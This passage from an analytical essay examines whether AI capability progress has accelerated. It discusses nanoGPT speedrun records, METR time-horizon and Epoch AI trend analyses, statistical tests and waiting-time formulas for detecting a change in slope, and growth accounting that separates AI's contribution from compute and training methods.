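Differences in difficulty fit most of the cases. A large program contains many separate flaws, and finding any one of them adds to an agent's count, whereas in a contest an agent has to improve on everything that dozens of people have already tried. This would explain why agents gained so little on nanoGPT and why AI's finds at curl were mostly minor. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rules out the simple version of this explanation, in which AI only picks up what people overlooked. AI may be better at finding proofs than at tuning a system in which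 every change interacts with the rest. Brunborg's run is another reason for caution, since it shows that nanoGPT still had a very large improvement left when the agents were finding gains of 1%.

### From speedruns to AI companies

Larger models have used ideas from the nanoGPT speedrun. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted one of them, the Muon optimizer. Willison (2026) quotes a January post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose small training project borrowed many improvements from the speedrun. Karpathy could train a model to GPT-2's level for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips became cheaper. When the speedrun's organisers applied an early version of their method to a model 12 times as large, the larger model cost 2.5 times less to train than Karpathy's earlier version.

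Other improvements work only at one size. Gundlach found that the gains were slightly larger for small models, and the contest's founder expects some of the methods not to scale. Gundlach also points out that overheads such as loading the data take up a larger share of the measured time as runs get shorter. Counting arithmetic operations instead of time would avoid this problem, and would also have revealed any saving that came from using idle processors.

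The contest also leaves out much of what AI companies do. It fixes the stream of training text, which was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments. It includes no reinforcement learning and none of the work needed to keep thousands of chips running together. Its contestants are mostly volunteers with public AI tools, while a company's researchers may have stronger models months earlier. A lack of acceleration in the speedrun is therefore weak evidence that research inside the companies has not accelerated.

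A steep one would not be conclusive either, because a large gain on one task can make little difference to a whole training run. METR cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, which made one heavily used piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and thereby reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

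## Testing whether a trend has changed slope

The apparent speedup in the nanoGPT record ranges from 1.3 to 8 times, depending on the baseline and on whether one run is counted. An analyst working with capability scores faces almost as many choices. A statistical test can show how easily scatter alone would produce the same bend, but the analyst still has to make those choices. The analyst chooses a series and the models to include, fits a straight line and some rival curves, compares them on data not used for fitting, and checks whether the result depends on a single model.

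### Choosing the series and its models

A change in slope means little unless one unit of the series represents the same amount of progress at every point on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability meets this condition, since a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability. If so, a claim that progress is "twice as fast" can be true only on a particular scale. The analyst should therefore choose the scale in advance, and put more trust in a change in slope that appears in several differently constructed measures than in one that appears in a single measure.

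Most analysts keep only the models that set a record when they came out. This removes small and cheap models that weren't meant to be the best, but it makes the result depend on which models someone tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured, and warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If an untested model would have set a record, the next record looks like a bigger leap than it was.

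In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One version kept only record-setting models. Another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two used a score for every day instead of every release.

### Frequent releases and the appearance of speed

The two daily versions differ in how they fill the time between releases, which matters when companies start releasing models more often. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year. The company releases one model at the start of each of the first two years, then one every three months.

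| Year | Scores of released models | Average best public score | Average with interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 | 118 |
| 3 | 124, 127, 130, 133 | 128.5 | 130 |
| 4 | 136, 139, 142, 145 | 140.5 | 142 |

The average best public score rises by 12 points from the first year to the second and by 16.5 from the second to the third, so progress looks about 1.4 times as fast. The larger gain appears because the public waits less time for each improvement; progress inside the company has not sped up. By the fourth year, the gain is back to 12 points.

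Epoch AI corrects for this by drawing a straight line between consecutive records instead of holding the score flat until the next release. With this interpolation, shown in the last column, the gain is 12 points every year. Epoch AI also measured its prediction errors on both interpolated days and release days, so that periods with many releases would not get more weight.

More frequent releases will raise a series of records somewhat through luck alone, even if the average model is no better, and interpolation doesn't correct for this. If models scatter around a trend and a company releases four in the time it used to release one, the best of the four will on average be about one standard deviation (the typical size of the scatter) above the trend.

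### The two-segment line

The simplest description of a change in slope is two straight lines joined at a date:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − d)

Here y is the score, t is time and d is the date of the break. Before d, the last term is zero and the line has slope b. After d, the slope is b + c, so the acceleration factor is (b + c) / b. For example, if y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and b and c are both 1.7, the time horizon doubles 1.7 times a year before the break and 3.4 times a year after it, an acceleration factor of 2.

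The two lines meet at d, so this formula can't describe a sudden jump. If a series jumped once and then continued at its old pace, the fitted slope may be steeper after d even though the true slope didn't change. An analyst can allow for a jump by adding a constant to every predicted score after d. Other alternatives to the straight line bend gradually and have no break date. For example, a quadratic curve steepens by a constant amount each year, while a hyperbolic curve approaches infinity at a specific date.

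The two-segment line always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it becomes a straight line when c is zero. Analysts often handle this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises a curve for each number estimated from the data. The two-segment line has two extra numbers, c and d, so for a series of 20 models it must reduce the total squared error by at least 26% to beat the straight line on BIC.

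### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

An analyst who tries a break at every possible date and keeps the one that reduces the error most will nearly always find a date that looks good, because chance puts a few high scores next to each other. Testing that date as if it were the only candidate ignores all the others the analyst tried.

The increase in false positives from searching for a break date is easiest to calculate for a long series without a trend, where the test is for a change in the average. The usual test statistic compares the reduction in squared error from allowing a break with the scatter that remains. In series with no break, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the date is fixed in advance, but about 40% of the time if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series for the date that gives the highest statistic.

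In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993), the economist Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of this highest value. To keep false alarms at 5% in the same example, the threshold must rise from 3.84 to about 8.7. The search leaves out both ends of the series because evidence for a break there would come from very few observations. Searching a wider range of dates requires a higher threshold.

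Andrews's test checks for a single break. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extends the approach to several. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that give the smallest squared error, subject to a minimum segment length. The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, each time using a threshold that accounts for the dates having been chosen by searching. This is useful when progress speeds up for a while and then returns to its earlier pace, because describing that pattern takes two breaks.

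Both methods rely on approximations meant for long series, and Andrews's thresholds assume that the data have no trend. A capability series has a steep trend and often fewer than 20 record-setting models, so a simulation is safer. The analyst generates 1,000 artificial series that follow the fitted straight line, with the real release dates and the same scatter, and finds the best-fitting break in each. If 120 of them have a break at least as strong as the one in the real series, chance alone would produce such a break 12% of the time.

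It is better still to choose the date for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the month when a company's engineers received a new coding agent, so there is only one date to test.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI judged its eight curves mainly by how well they predicted the performance of later models. It used the four measures already described, including the index of coding tasks, which comes from the WeirdML benchmark. The curves were a straight line, a line with at most one break (Epoch AI used BIC to decide whether to include it), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen gradually.

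For the ECI, Epoch AI tested each curve with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted the curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. A curve that fits the scatter in old data will usually predict new data badly, so this test does not favor a curve just for being more flexible.

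The result can depend on how far ahead the curves predict. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, but chose in advance to use six months as its main measure. A shorter horizon would barely test a forecast, and a longer one would leave few predictions to check.

On the three measures that sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Several of the gradually steepening curves also predicted each one well, so the two- to threefold difference in slope is strong evidence of a speed-up but not a precise estimate of the rate.

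To check whether the ranking of curves depended on a single model, Epoch AI removed each observation in turn and repeated the comparison. For the daily series, it removed a block of 10% of the days, since removing a single day would change almost nothing. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the set of best curves. With 20 models, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial to stay. Epoch AI describes this as a rough stability check, not a formal significance test.

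The comparison probably favours the separate lines a little, because only this method uses whether a future model is a reasoning model to predict its score. Splitting the data by model type also avoids a search for a break date, but the choice of split was partly based on hindsight, since people already knew that progress had seemed faster after reasoning models arrived. Several other changes in training came within the same few months, and the fit cannot separate their effects.

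The three measures are also less independent than they look, because they cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use the results for training. Progress in writing or legal judgement may not have sped up in the same way.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML's record before reasoning models is so short that the test could easily have missed a real change, so this result does little to contradict the other three.

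### METR's time horizon

METR's original paper in March 2025 found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated them with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR calculated them.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
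|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time is 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. A round figure for the recent pace is a doubling every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Dividing the long-run doubling time of 196 days by 89 gives an acceleration factor of 2.2, but the long-run trend includes the fast recent years, so a comparison with only the earlier years would give a higher factor.

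Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, with almost the same models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its late end. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them better overall.

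The new long-run trend also combines estimates from two sets of tasks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates alongside new ones for later models. If the new tasks would have lowered those three estimates as they lowered GPT-4's, the combined trend understates progress up to GPT-4 and exaggerates any later acceleration. An analyst testing for a break should use only models measured on the same tasks, even if that means a shorter series.

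The shape of the curve is still uncertain, even with more data. METR's 2025 paper found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the newer data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. So even a real bend may not show whether progress has settled at a new speed or is still speeding up.

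The time-horizon series is now close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. No task takes people longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. At one doubling every three and a half months, the best models would have passed 16 hours about six weeks later. The time horizon on these tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether progress changed pace after the spring of 2026. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

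### Errors in levels and errors in slopes

If an error multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, it shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that mainly affects the newest models does change the slope, and the change is largest when the series is short.

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested how much its time-horizon estimates depend on the curve that relates a model's success rate to task length. Reasonable alternatives lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Opus 4.6's horizon even fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Failures on these short tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, so it predicted too much success on long tasks.

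Reducing the newest model's horizon by 35% removes 0.62 of a doubling. If a two-year trend has a doubling time of 3.5 months, measured from its first model to its last, this correction to the last model lengthens the doubling time to 3.8 months. In a six-month trend, the same correction lengthens it from 3.5 to 5.5 months. An error that hardly affects the trend since 2024 could therefore hide or create most of an acceleration in the latest half-year.

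The choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of curve. According to METR, it often makes a single model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the few public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

Horizons at 80% success provide only a limited independent check. METR (2026) explains that its success curve has only two parameters, so better performance on hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon. This weakens the evidence from the 80% series, in which the climb after GPT-4 seemed to fade.

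METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption when they re-analysed 26 models in October. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

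Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one. It changed horizon estimates mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals. They do not report a new doubling time. They also calculated an ability score for each model that does not depend on human completion times. After rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's logarithmic horizons. The bend in METR's series should therefore appear in the ability scores too, so the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is unlikely to have created it. Tasks longer than a day could still include another flat or steep stretch, which would bend a future series without any change in the pace of progress.

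For the November check in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's figures for how long people take to complete the tasks. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact, although some tasks have only one or two successful attempts and others have only an estimate. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%.

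The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The figures for failed attempts illustrate why. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the difference would add only 0.2 of a doubling over the whole series. ErnestScribbler names one possible bias that could not be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and so are the horizons of the newest models. Growth would then have been faster than METR's trend suggests.

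Changing the definition of the horizon can change its doubling time far more than any of these corrections. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the standard a model has to meet falls as tasks get longer. On this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Neither figure is evidence of acceleration by itself, and neither is the 3.6-fold difference between them, which comes only from the change of definition.

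## How long it takes before a change is statistically clear

Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year and its pace suddenly doubles. After a month, a new model will be only about 1 point above the old trend, too little to distinguish from ordinary scatter. After a year, it will be about 15 points above, which is hard to miss. The time needed to detect a change depends on its size, the amount of scatter and the number of models, and a short formula gives a rough estimate.

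Atmospheric scientists needed such formulas long before AI researchers did. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) calculates how many years of measurements it takes to detect a steady trend in data as variable as ozone measurements. *On detection of turnaround and recovery in trend for ozone* (Reinsel, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2002) considers a change of slope at a known date. It estimates that at middle latitudes, a change in the rate of ozone loss would become detectable 7 to 8 years after it began, and an actual rise in ozone only after 15 to 25 years.

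### The simplest case

Assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows the date on which it may have changed. The analyst subtracts the old trend from every later score. If nothing has changed, the remainders scatter around zero. If the slope has changed, they scatter around a line that starts at zero on the break date and moves steadily away from it. The formula needs four quantities:

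- d is the change in slope. If the index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, d is 15.
- s is the scatter, meaning the standard deviation of the models around the trend.
- n is the number of measurements a year.
- T is the number of years since the break.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated change of slope, is then approximately:

standard error = s / √(n × T³ / 3)

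The cube appears because later models provide more information about the slope than early ones. A model released t years after the break is d × t away from the old trend, and its weight in the estimate is proportional to t². Summing t² for n models a year over T years gives about n × T³ / 3. Waiting two years instead of one therefore reduces the standard error by almost two thirds.

At the usual 5% level, the analyst announces a change only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which luck alone would produce 5% of the time. A true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and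 solving for T gives the waiting time:

T = cube root of [3 × (2.8 × s / d)² / n]

This illustrates how the quantities interact, but real series are messier. When T covers only two or three models, their exact release dates also matter.

### Four examples

Suppose an efficiency series grows threefold a year, so its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.477 a year. If the pace doubles, d is also 0.477. If the pace becomes 1.3 times as fast, d is 0.143. With four estimates a year and a scatter of half an order of magnitude, which means a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about three, the doubling takes about 1.9 years to become statistically clear. This is the cube root of 3/4 × (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.477)², or 6.5.

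The other series is a capability index that rises 15 points a year, with a scatter of 3 points and six models a year.

| Series | Change in pace | Wait in years | Measurements in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2 times | 1.9 | 7 |
| Efficiency | 1.3 times | 4.2 | 17 |
| Capability index | 2 times | 0.5 | 3 |
| Capability index | 1.3 times | 1.2 | 7 |

A change becomes clear much sooner in the index because its scatter equals only about two and a half months of progress, while the scatter in the efficiency series equals more than a year. The figures used for the index are fairly realistic. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The fit statistics in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* imply a scatter of about 3 points around its two-segment line. Six models a year is somewhat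 generous, since that analysis found 17 record-setting models in four years.

An analyst who detects a change at this point still knows little about its size, which takes longer to estimate precisely. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 70% of a change of 2.8 standard errors. An estimated doubling would therefore have an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 times the old pace.

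### Why better data helps so little

The wait grows with the two-thirds power of the scatter. Weatherhead and colleagues found the same power for detecting an ordinary trend. Halving the scatter cuts the wait by only 37%. Quadrupling the number of measurements has the same effect, because the wait shrinks with the cube root of that number. To halve the wait, an analyst would have to remove about 65% of the scatter or collect eight times as many measurements.

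Some of the scatter also comes from real differences between models, which more testing can't remove. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% interval of about 151.5 to 158.4, which implies a measurement error of roughly 2 points. If all models had independent errors of that size, perfect measurement would reduce the total scatter from 3 points to about 2.2 and shorten the wait by about a fifth.

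The size of the change matters as much as the scatter, because the two enter the formula only as a ratio. A 1.3-fold speed-up changes the slope only 30% as much as a doubling does, so it takes 2.2 times as long to detect. This is a problem because many plausible values for research uplift imply a speed-up closer to 1.3 than to 2.

### What makes the wait longer

An analyst rarely knows the old slope exactly. Suppose the old slope comes from L years of data with the same scatter and the same number of measurements a year, and call the result of the simple formula the basic wait. The new waiting time is:

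basic wait / (1 − basic wait / L)

With four years of old data, the wait to detect a doubling in the efficiency series rises from 1.9 to 3.5 years. The wait for a 1.3-fold change becomes infinite, because the basic wait of 4.2 years is longer than the old record. However precisely the analyst measures the new slope, the old one remains too uncertain to reveal a change that small. Nobody can later extend the record from before AI assistance, so its length permanently limits how small a change an analyst can detect.

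Searching for the break date raises the threshold for significance. In the example from the discussion of Andrews's test, it rose from 3.84 to 8.7, or from 1.96 to about 2.95 standard errors. A similar increase here would lengthen the wait by about 22%, though this is a rough guide because the example had no trend.

Correlated errors also lengthen the wait when models released close together share them but models released further apart do not. For example, several releases in a row may build on the same unusually good base model, so all of them will lie above the trend, which looks like a new slope. Errors shared by all models do not have this effect. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every time horizon but hardly affects the slope, which is why Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, trust the slope more than any single horizon.

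Weatherhead and colleagues measure how strongly errors persist by the correlation between each error and the next. In one of their cases, detecting a trend in monthly measurements takes 16.3 years if the errors are independent and 23.4 years, about 1.4 times as long, if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation is hard to estimate. From two years of monthly data, they estimate a wait of about 14 years at one Japanese station, but the true wait could be anywhere from 9 to 20 years. Public AI series have far fewer data points than that. Some errors persist for so long that the correlation between neighbouring errors understates the delay. *Impact of long-range correlations on trend detection in total ozone* finds that such errors delay the expected detection of ozone recovery in northern middle and high latitudes from about 2030 to about 2045.

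The next table applies each complication to the four examples. It uses four years of old data and a correlation of 0.5.

| Example | Basic wait | Unknown date | Correlated errors | Uncertain old slope | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 2 times | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 18 |
| Efficiency, 1.3 times | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 | never | never |
| Index, 2 times | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
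| Index, 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

The figures in the last column are very sensitive to the assumptions, but the difference between the rows is not. A good capability index can reveal a doubling within about a year under unfavourable conditions. An efficiency series as noisy as this one is nearly useless for detecting such a change.

The wait is longer still if the series may have jumped on the break date, because the analyst then has to estimate the new line's starting height instead of assuming that it starts from the old line. Even with a known date and a known old slope, this doubles the standard error and makes the wait about 1.6 times as long. Weatherhead and colleagues similarly found that a sudden shift in level, such as one caused by a new instrument, can add 50% or more to the wait. The AI equivalent of a new instrument is a new set of benchmark tasks or a new way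 of running the models.

### Delays before there is anything to measure

The formula measures time from when the public series bends, which happens only after the faster research has led to a released model. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), dates each model by its public announcement, as most analysts do, so the series doesn't show any of the delay between the faster research and the release.

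Evaluation adds further delay. For two of the models in that paper, METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each adapting the software through which the model works. METR may also not measure a model until some time after its release. Skipping a model is worse than measuring it late, because it permanently reduces n.

Suppose AI doubles the pace of research at a company on 1 January, and each model takes six months from its final design to its release. The public series begins to bend on 1 July. If outsiders use the capability index above and already know the date of the change and the old trend, the change becomes statistically clear in the middle of the following January. If the last evaluation takes a month, they know in February, 13 months after the speed-up began. They would need 21 months to detect a 1.3-fold speed-up.

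A company can shorten this delay by testing its own models during training, as often as it likes, instead of waiting for release. However, two checkpoints from the same training run share most of their errors, so testing 24 checkpoints a year provides much less information than testing 24 separate models. Outsiders who rely on the company's own account face a different delay. Anthropic finished a risk report in February 2026, but METR (2026) did not publish its review of the section on AI research until 8 May. The review criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully.

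### How long the 2024 acceleration took to recognise

The speed-up that came with reasoning models is the best available check on these calculations because analysts now largely agree that it happened, though they agree less about when. Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and finds a similar break in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, slightly after the ECI interval ends. The early ECI date may be a side effect of fitting a line that can bend but not jump, because a jump in scores in September would make the fitted line bend earlier.

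| Date | Event | Months after April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best-fitting break in the ECI | 0 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first reasoning models | 5 |
| March 2025 | METR suspects a faster trend | 11 |
| December 2025 | End of the data in Epoch AI's first test | 20 |
| January 2026 | METR publishes a much shorter doubling time | 21 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI reports strong evidence on three of four measures | 24 |

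In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated the recent trend from only six models released in 2024 and 2025. Their time horizons seemed to be growing faster than before, but the paper called the difference difficult to distinguish from noise and recommended a formal test for a change of slope. A revised version added o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but wrote only that the trend "may have accelerated". Their caution was reasonable, because one model above the trend could equally reflect a one-time jump rather than faster growth, and adding one model to six provides little more evidence.

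More models and better tests became available over the next year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (29 January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* took this as confirmation of the earlier suspicion, although METR stressed that the trend depends on which tasks it uses. In April, Epoch AI described the acceleration as clear. Counting from April 2024, it took 11 months to suspect the change and two years to report it as established on several measures. Counting from METR's own break date of October 2024, it took 5 and 18 months.

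The formula predicts roughly the delay seen in Epoch AI's first analysis, where the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. With a scatter of 3 points and 17 records in four years, the basic wait is 1.0 year. The data began in December 2021, which leaves 2.3 years for estimating the old slope and lengthens the wait to about 21 months. Epoch AI's data ended 20 months after the break. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI also had to search for the date of the break, which should have lengthened the wait further. The evidence for a break was moderate. The two-segment line had a better BIC than a straight line in about 80% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the interval for the acceleration factor ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

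In the meantime, the best ECI score rose 27 points, from 127 in April 2024 to 154 in November 2025. At the old pace, it would have risen about 13 points. Over the same period, the longest time horizon on METR's original tasks grew 34-fold, from about 9 minutes to 4 hours and 49 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, it would have grown about sevenfold.

By the time the evidence for this acceleration was solid, Todd was already asking, in spring 2026, whether the previous three months marked the start of another. Three months of data like the index in the examples contain only one or two models, enough to reliably detect an acceleration only if it is about fourfold or more. Such limited data can give reason to suspect an acceleration, as METR's six models did, but a non-significant result after three months is almost no evidence against one.

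### Progress during the wait

If the pace of progress doubles and stays doubled, the field gains an extra year of progress for every year the change goes unnoticed. The gain could be larger if the acceleration compounds, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. *METR Time Horizons* puts the point much later, predicting that AI will make research inside the companies about twice as fast when horizons reach around six months. The best models had horizons of about 12 hours in early 2026, so by METR's tens-of-hours estimate the effect should be starting about now.

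A compounding speed-up is harder to detect early than a sudden one because it starts from the old pace. Suppose the pace of a company's research rises steadily from its old level, doubling every year. After one year, the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 1.4 years at the old pace, compared with 2 years' worth if the pace had doubled suddenly at the start. After three years, the compounding speed-up has produced more progress, about 10 years' worth compared with 6.

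The table shows how far research would get before outsiders could detect the change in the capability index. The figures include the seven months for training, release and evaluation, and assume outsiders know the date of the change and the trend before it.

| Change in pace | Years until detection | Pace by then, relative to old | Progress made, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, 1.3 times | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
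| Sudden, 2 times | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Doubles every three years | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Doubles every year | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Outsiders would detect a sudden doubling in the pace of research after about a year, when research would be about a year ahead of where it would have been at the old pace. If the pace doubled every year, research would be about a year and a half ahead by the time they detected the change, and moving more than three times as fast as before. METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up for Anthropic. A speed-up of that size could be either a sudden doubling or part of a yearly doubling, and outsiders could not tell which from its first months.

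Compounding may be slower than this. A July 2026 report from Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results. But the waits in the table are also optimistic, because real analysts are uncertain about the old slopes and the dates. If a yearly doubling went unrecognised for two years, as the 2024 break did, research would by then be four times as fast, and the company would have made progress that would have taken more than four years at the old rate.

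## Separating AI's contribution from compute, spending and new training methods

A company whose models start to improve faster has usually bought chips, hired staff, paid for data and changed its training methods, as well as adopting better AI tools. An analyst estimates AI's contribution by subtracting the improvement that the other changes should have produced from the total.

### The rival causes

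The table shows how fast each input has been growing. The figure for data comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and the others from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Input | Recent growth | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 | Reliable figures for models since 2024 |
| Compute for experiments | About 3.3-fold a year, if it keeps pace with the world's AI chips | Each company's own figures |
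| Staff | 2- to 3-fold a year, 2023–2025 | How many are researchers |
| Training data | 2.5-fold a year in size | How much companies spend on it |
| Reinforcement learning | No public series | How much compute it uses |
| Longer reasoning at run time | No public series | How much compute each answer uses |
| AI tools for research | 100-fold in six months, as a share of OpenAI's research compute | The share itself |

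Public compute figures understate the importance of experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for the final training of its models. An analyst who looks only at final training runs misses most of the compute behind a company's progress.

The last row measures AI's contribution rather than a competing explanation. OpenAI announced the 100-fold rise in July 2026 but did not give the share of research compute. That share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different effects on research.

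An input that grows at a steady rate can explain fast progress but can't easily explain an acceleration. Training compute had already been growing four- to fivefold a year for over a decade when capability trends accelerated in 2024. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are better explanations because companies had used little of either and could increase them very quickly. That growth has to slow down, because once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't keep growing much faster than the company's total supply. An acceleration that comes from these methods should therefore fade, while one that comes from AI doing research should persist or grow.

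### Growth accounting

Economists separate the causes of growth with growth accounting. They add up the growth that the measured inputs should have produced and subtract it from total growth. They call the remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are remainders, meaning the progress left over after subtracting the contributions the analyst measured, such as compute. A remainder therefore includes the effects of everything the analyst did not measure, as well as any errors in the measurements. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), for example, calculates one from the time professionals need to complete tasks with help from an AI model. Its remainder includes better algorithms, but also whatever people have learned about using the models.

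Suppose the capability index for a company's models rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency both used to triple every year, so the index rose 14.3 points a year. Now it rises 21.4 points a year, 1.5 times as fast. The company's records show that its training compute now grows 5.2-fold a year instead of threefold.

| Source of growth | Points a year before | Points a year now | Increase |
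|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.1 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Remainder (better algorithms) | 7.1 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Total | 14.3 | 21.4 | 7.1 |

Training compute explains half of the acceleration. The other half comes from algorithms, which are improving 1.5 times as fast as before, but AI is not the only possible cause. If the company also has 1.5 times as much compute for experiments as it would have had on its old trend, and labour and compute carry equal weight in research, the extra compute speeds up research by a factor of 1.5^0.5, or 1.22. That leaves another factor of 1.22 unexplained. Splitting the algorithmic half equally between the two factors puts AI's contribution at no more than about a quarter of the whole acceleration, and it could be less if extra staff or better data also helped.

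The answer depends on the weights. These can be set by how a company divides its spending, because a company that spends sensibly will put more money into the inputs that matter more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay. Giving labour a weight of one third reduces the unexplained share of the acceleration in the example from a quarter to a sixth.

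The hardest choice is whether to credit AI or compute when a company buys more compute because of AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, and Tadepalli argues that the company then has a strong incentive to expand its compute for experiments in proportion. AI is the reason the company has the extra compute, even though AI did not do the work that the compute does. Tadepalli credits this work to compute, and so gets a smaller share for AI at Anthropic than METR does. Analysts should say which rule they use, because two analysts could agree on every measurement and still report very different shares.

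Growth accounting also needs data from several models. Todd points out that Mythos is a single data point, and that its high scores might be explained by an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic can't keep repeating.

### What caused the 2024 break

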